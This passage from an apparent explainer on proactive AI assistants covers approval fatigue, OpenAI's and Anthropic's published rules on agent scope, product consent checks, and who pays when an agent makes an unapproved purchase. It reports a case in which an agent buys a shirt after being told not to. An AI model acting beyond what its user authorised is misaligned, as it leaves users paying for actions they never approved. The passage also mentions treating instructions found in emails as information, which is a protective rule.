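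If fatigue does occur, the 0.1 counted for the attention each request takes is too low, because each request also makes the others less effective at catching mistakes. Suppose one more trivial request makes Maya 1 percentage point more likely to approve a wrong proposal, and she sees 20 other proposals that day, each with a 0.4 chance of being wrong. The extra request then adds 20 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.08 of harm, nearly as much as the 0.1 already counted.

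Yan suggests that the assistant learn narrower rules from repeated approvals. If Maya always approves messages to Tom, the assistant could offer to stop asking about those while still asking about new recipients. Maya would then get fewer requests, though the new rule would also be based on any approvals she gave without thinking.

### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI tells its models to stay within a scope agreed with the user. The scope covers the tasks the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and the points at which it must stop and ask. It should be a structured record, with entries such as permitted tools and maximum cost, and must include a time after which the assistant stops. The assistant may not go beyond the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest. When the user's goals are unclear, it should minimise the expected harm from misunderstandings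 that can't be reversed.

In one of the examples, which is close to Maya's case, a user is having difficulty with a peer. The assistant can suggest what to do but must never message the peer on its own initiative. By that standard, an assistant with no instruction from Maya shouldn't answer Tom, however sure it is of her wishes. But these rules mostly assume that somebody has assigned a task. A proactive assistant would need a standing scope, such as "look after my calendar", and would have to guess whether that includes budget reviews.

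Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) tells the company's model, Claude, to ask when a request is truly ambiguous but not to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. Claude should treat instructions in an email as information, not as commands. It should also raise doubts before it starts a task, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through.

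Askell and Carlsmith accept that fixed rules make more sense where errors are severe or a model's judgement may not be reliable enough. Sending an email based on a guess about what someone wants often meets both conditions, which favours OpenAI's stricter approach for irreversible actions. Judgement is probably enough for an action such as placing a private calendar hold on Friday. Neither document specifies how probable a goal must be before the assistant acts on it. Both describe intended behaviour, which the companies acknowledge their models don't always follow. OpenAI updated its rules again in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* don't concern the scope of an assistant's actions.

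Products apply these principles through software that can block an action whatever the model decides. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, its programming agent, Claude Code, can read files in its working folder without approval but must ask before changing anything, though users can give lasting permission for routine tasks. Muse's fixed consent rule protects users even when the model is confident and wrong, but it also requires them to approve actions they would obviously want. Grok Bot's automatic check avoids many of those requests, but when it misses a mistake, the action proceeds without the user being asked.

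### Who pays for an unapproved purchase?

When these safeguards fail and an assistant buys something by mistake, the user may have to pay. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that banks treat such a purchase as authorised, much as if the user had lent somebody a credit card. It based this on the informed opinion of one person, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, rather than on a survey of banks' terms. The article named American Express as the only card provider that offered protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Painter recommends giving the assistant read-only access or, if it needs to spend, a separate account with a limited balance.

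It can also be hard to prove what the user authorised. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent company has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate without linking the charge to the instruction.

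One remedy would be to turn the user's request into limits that every company involved can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve these limits before the agent starts, though a careless user might click through without reading them. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require real-time records of what such agents do for their users. But Fortune notes that it wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting different companies' records.

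In California, companies can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to Vogel. This removes one defence, but a user would still need grounds for a claim. In Yeh's case, a record could show that he had asked only which tables were open, but somebody would still have to decide whether he, Instinct or the restaurant should pay the $200.
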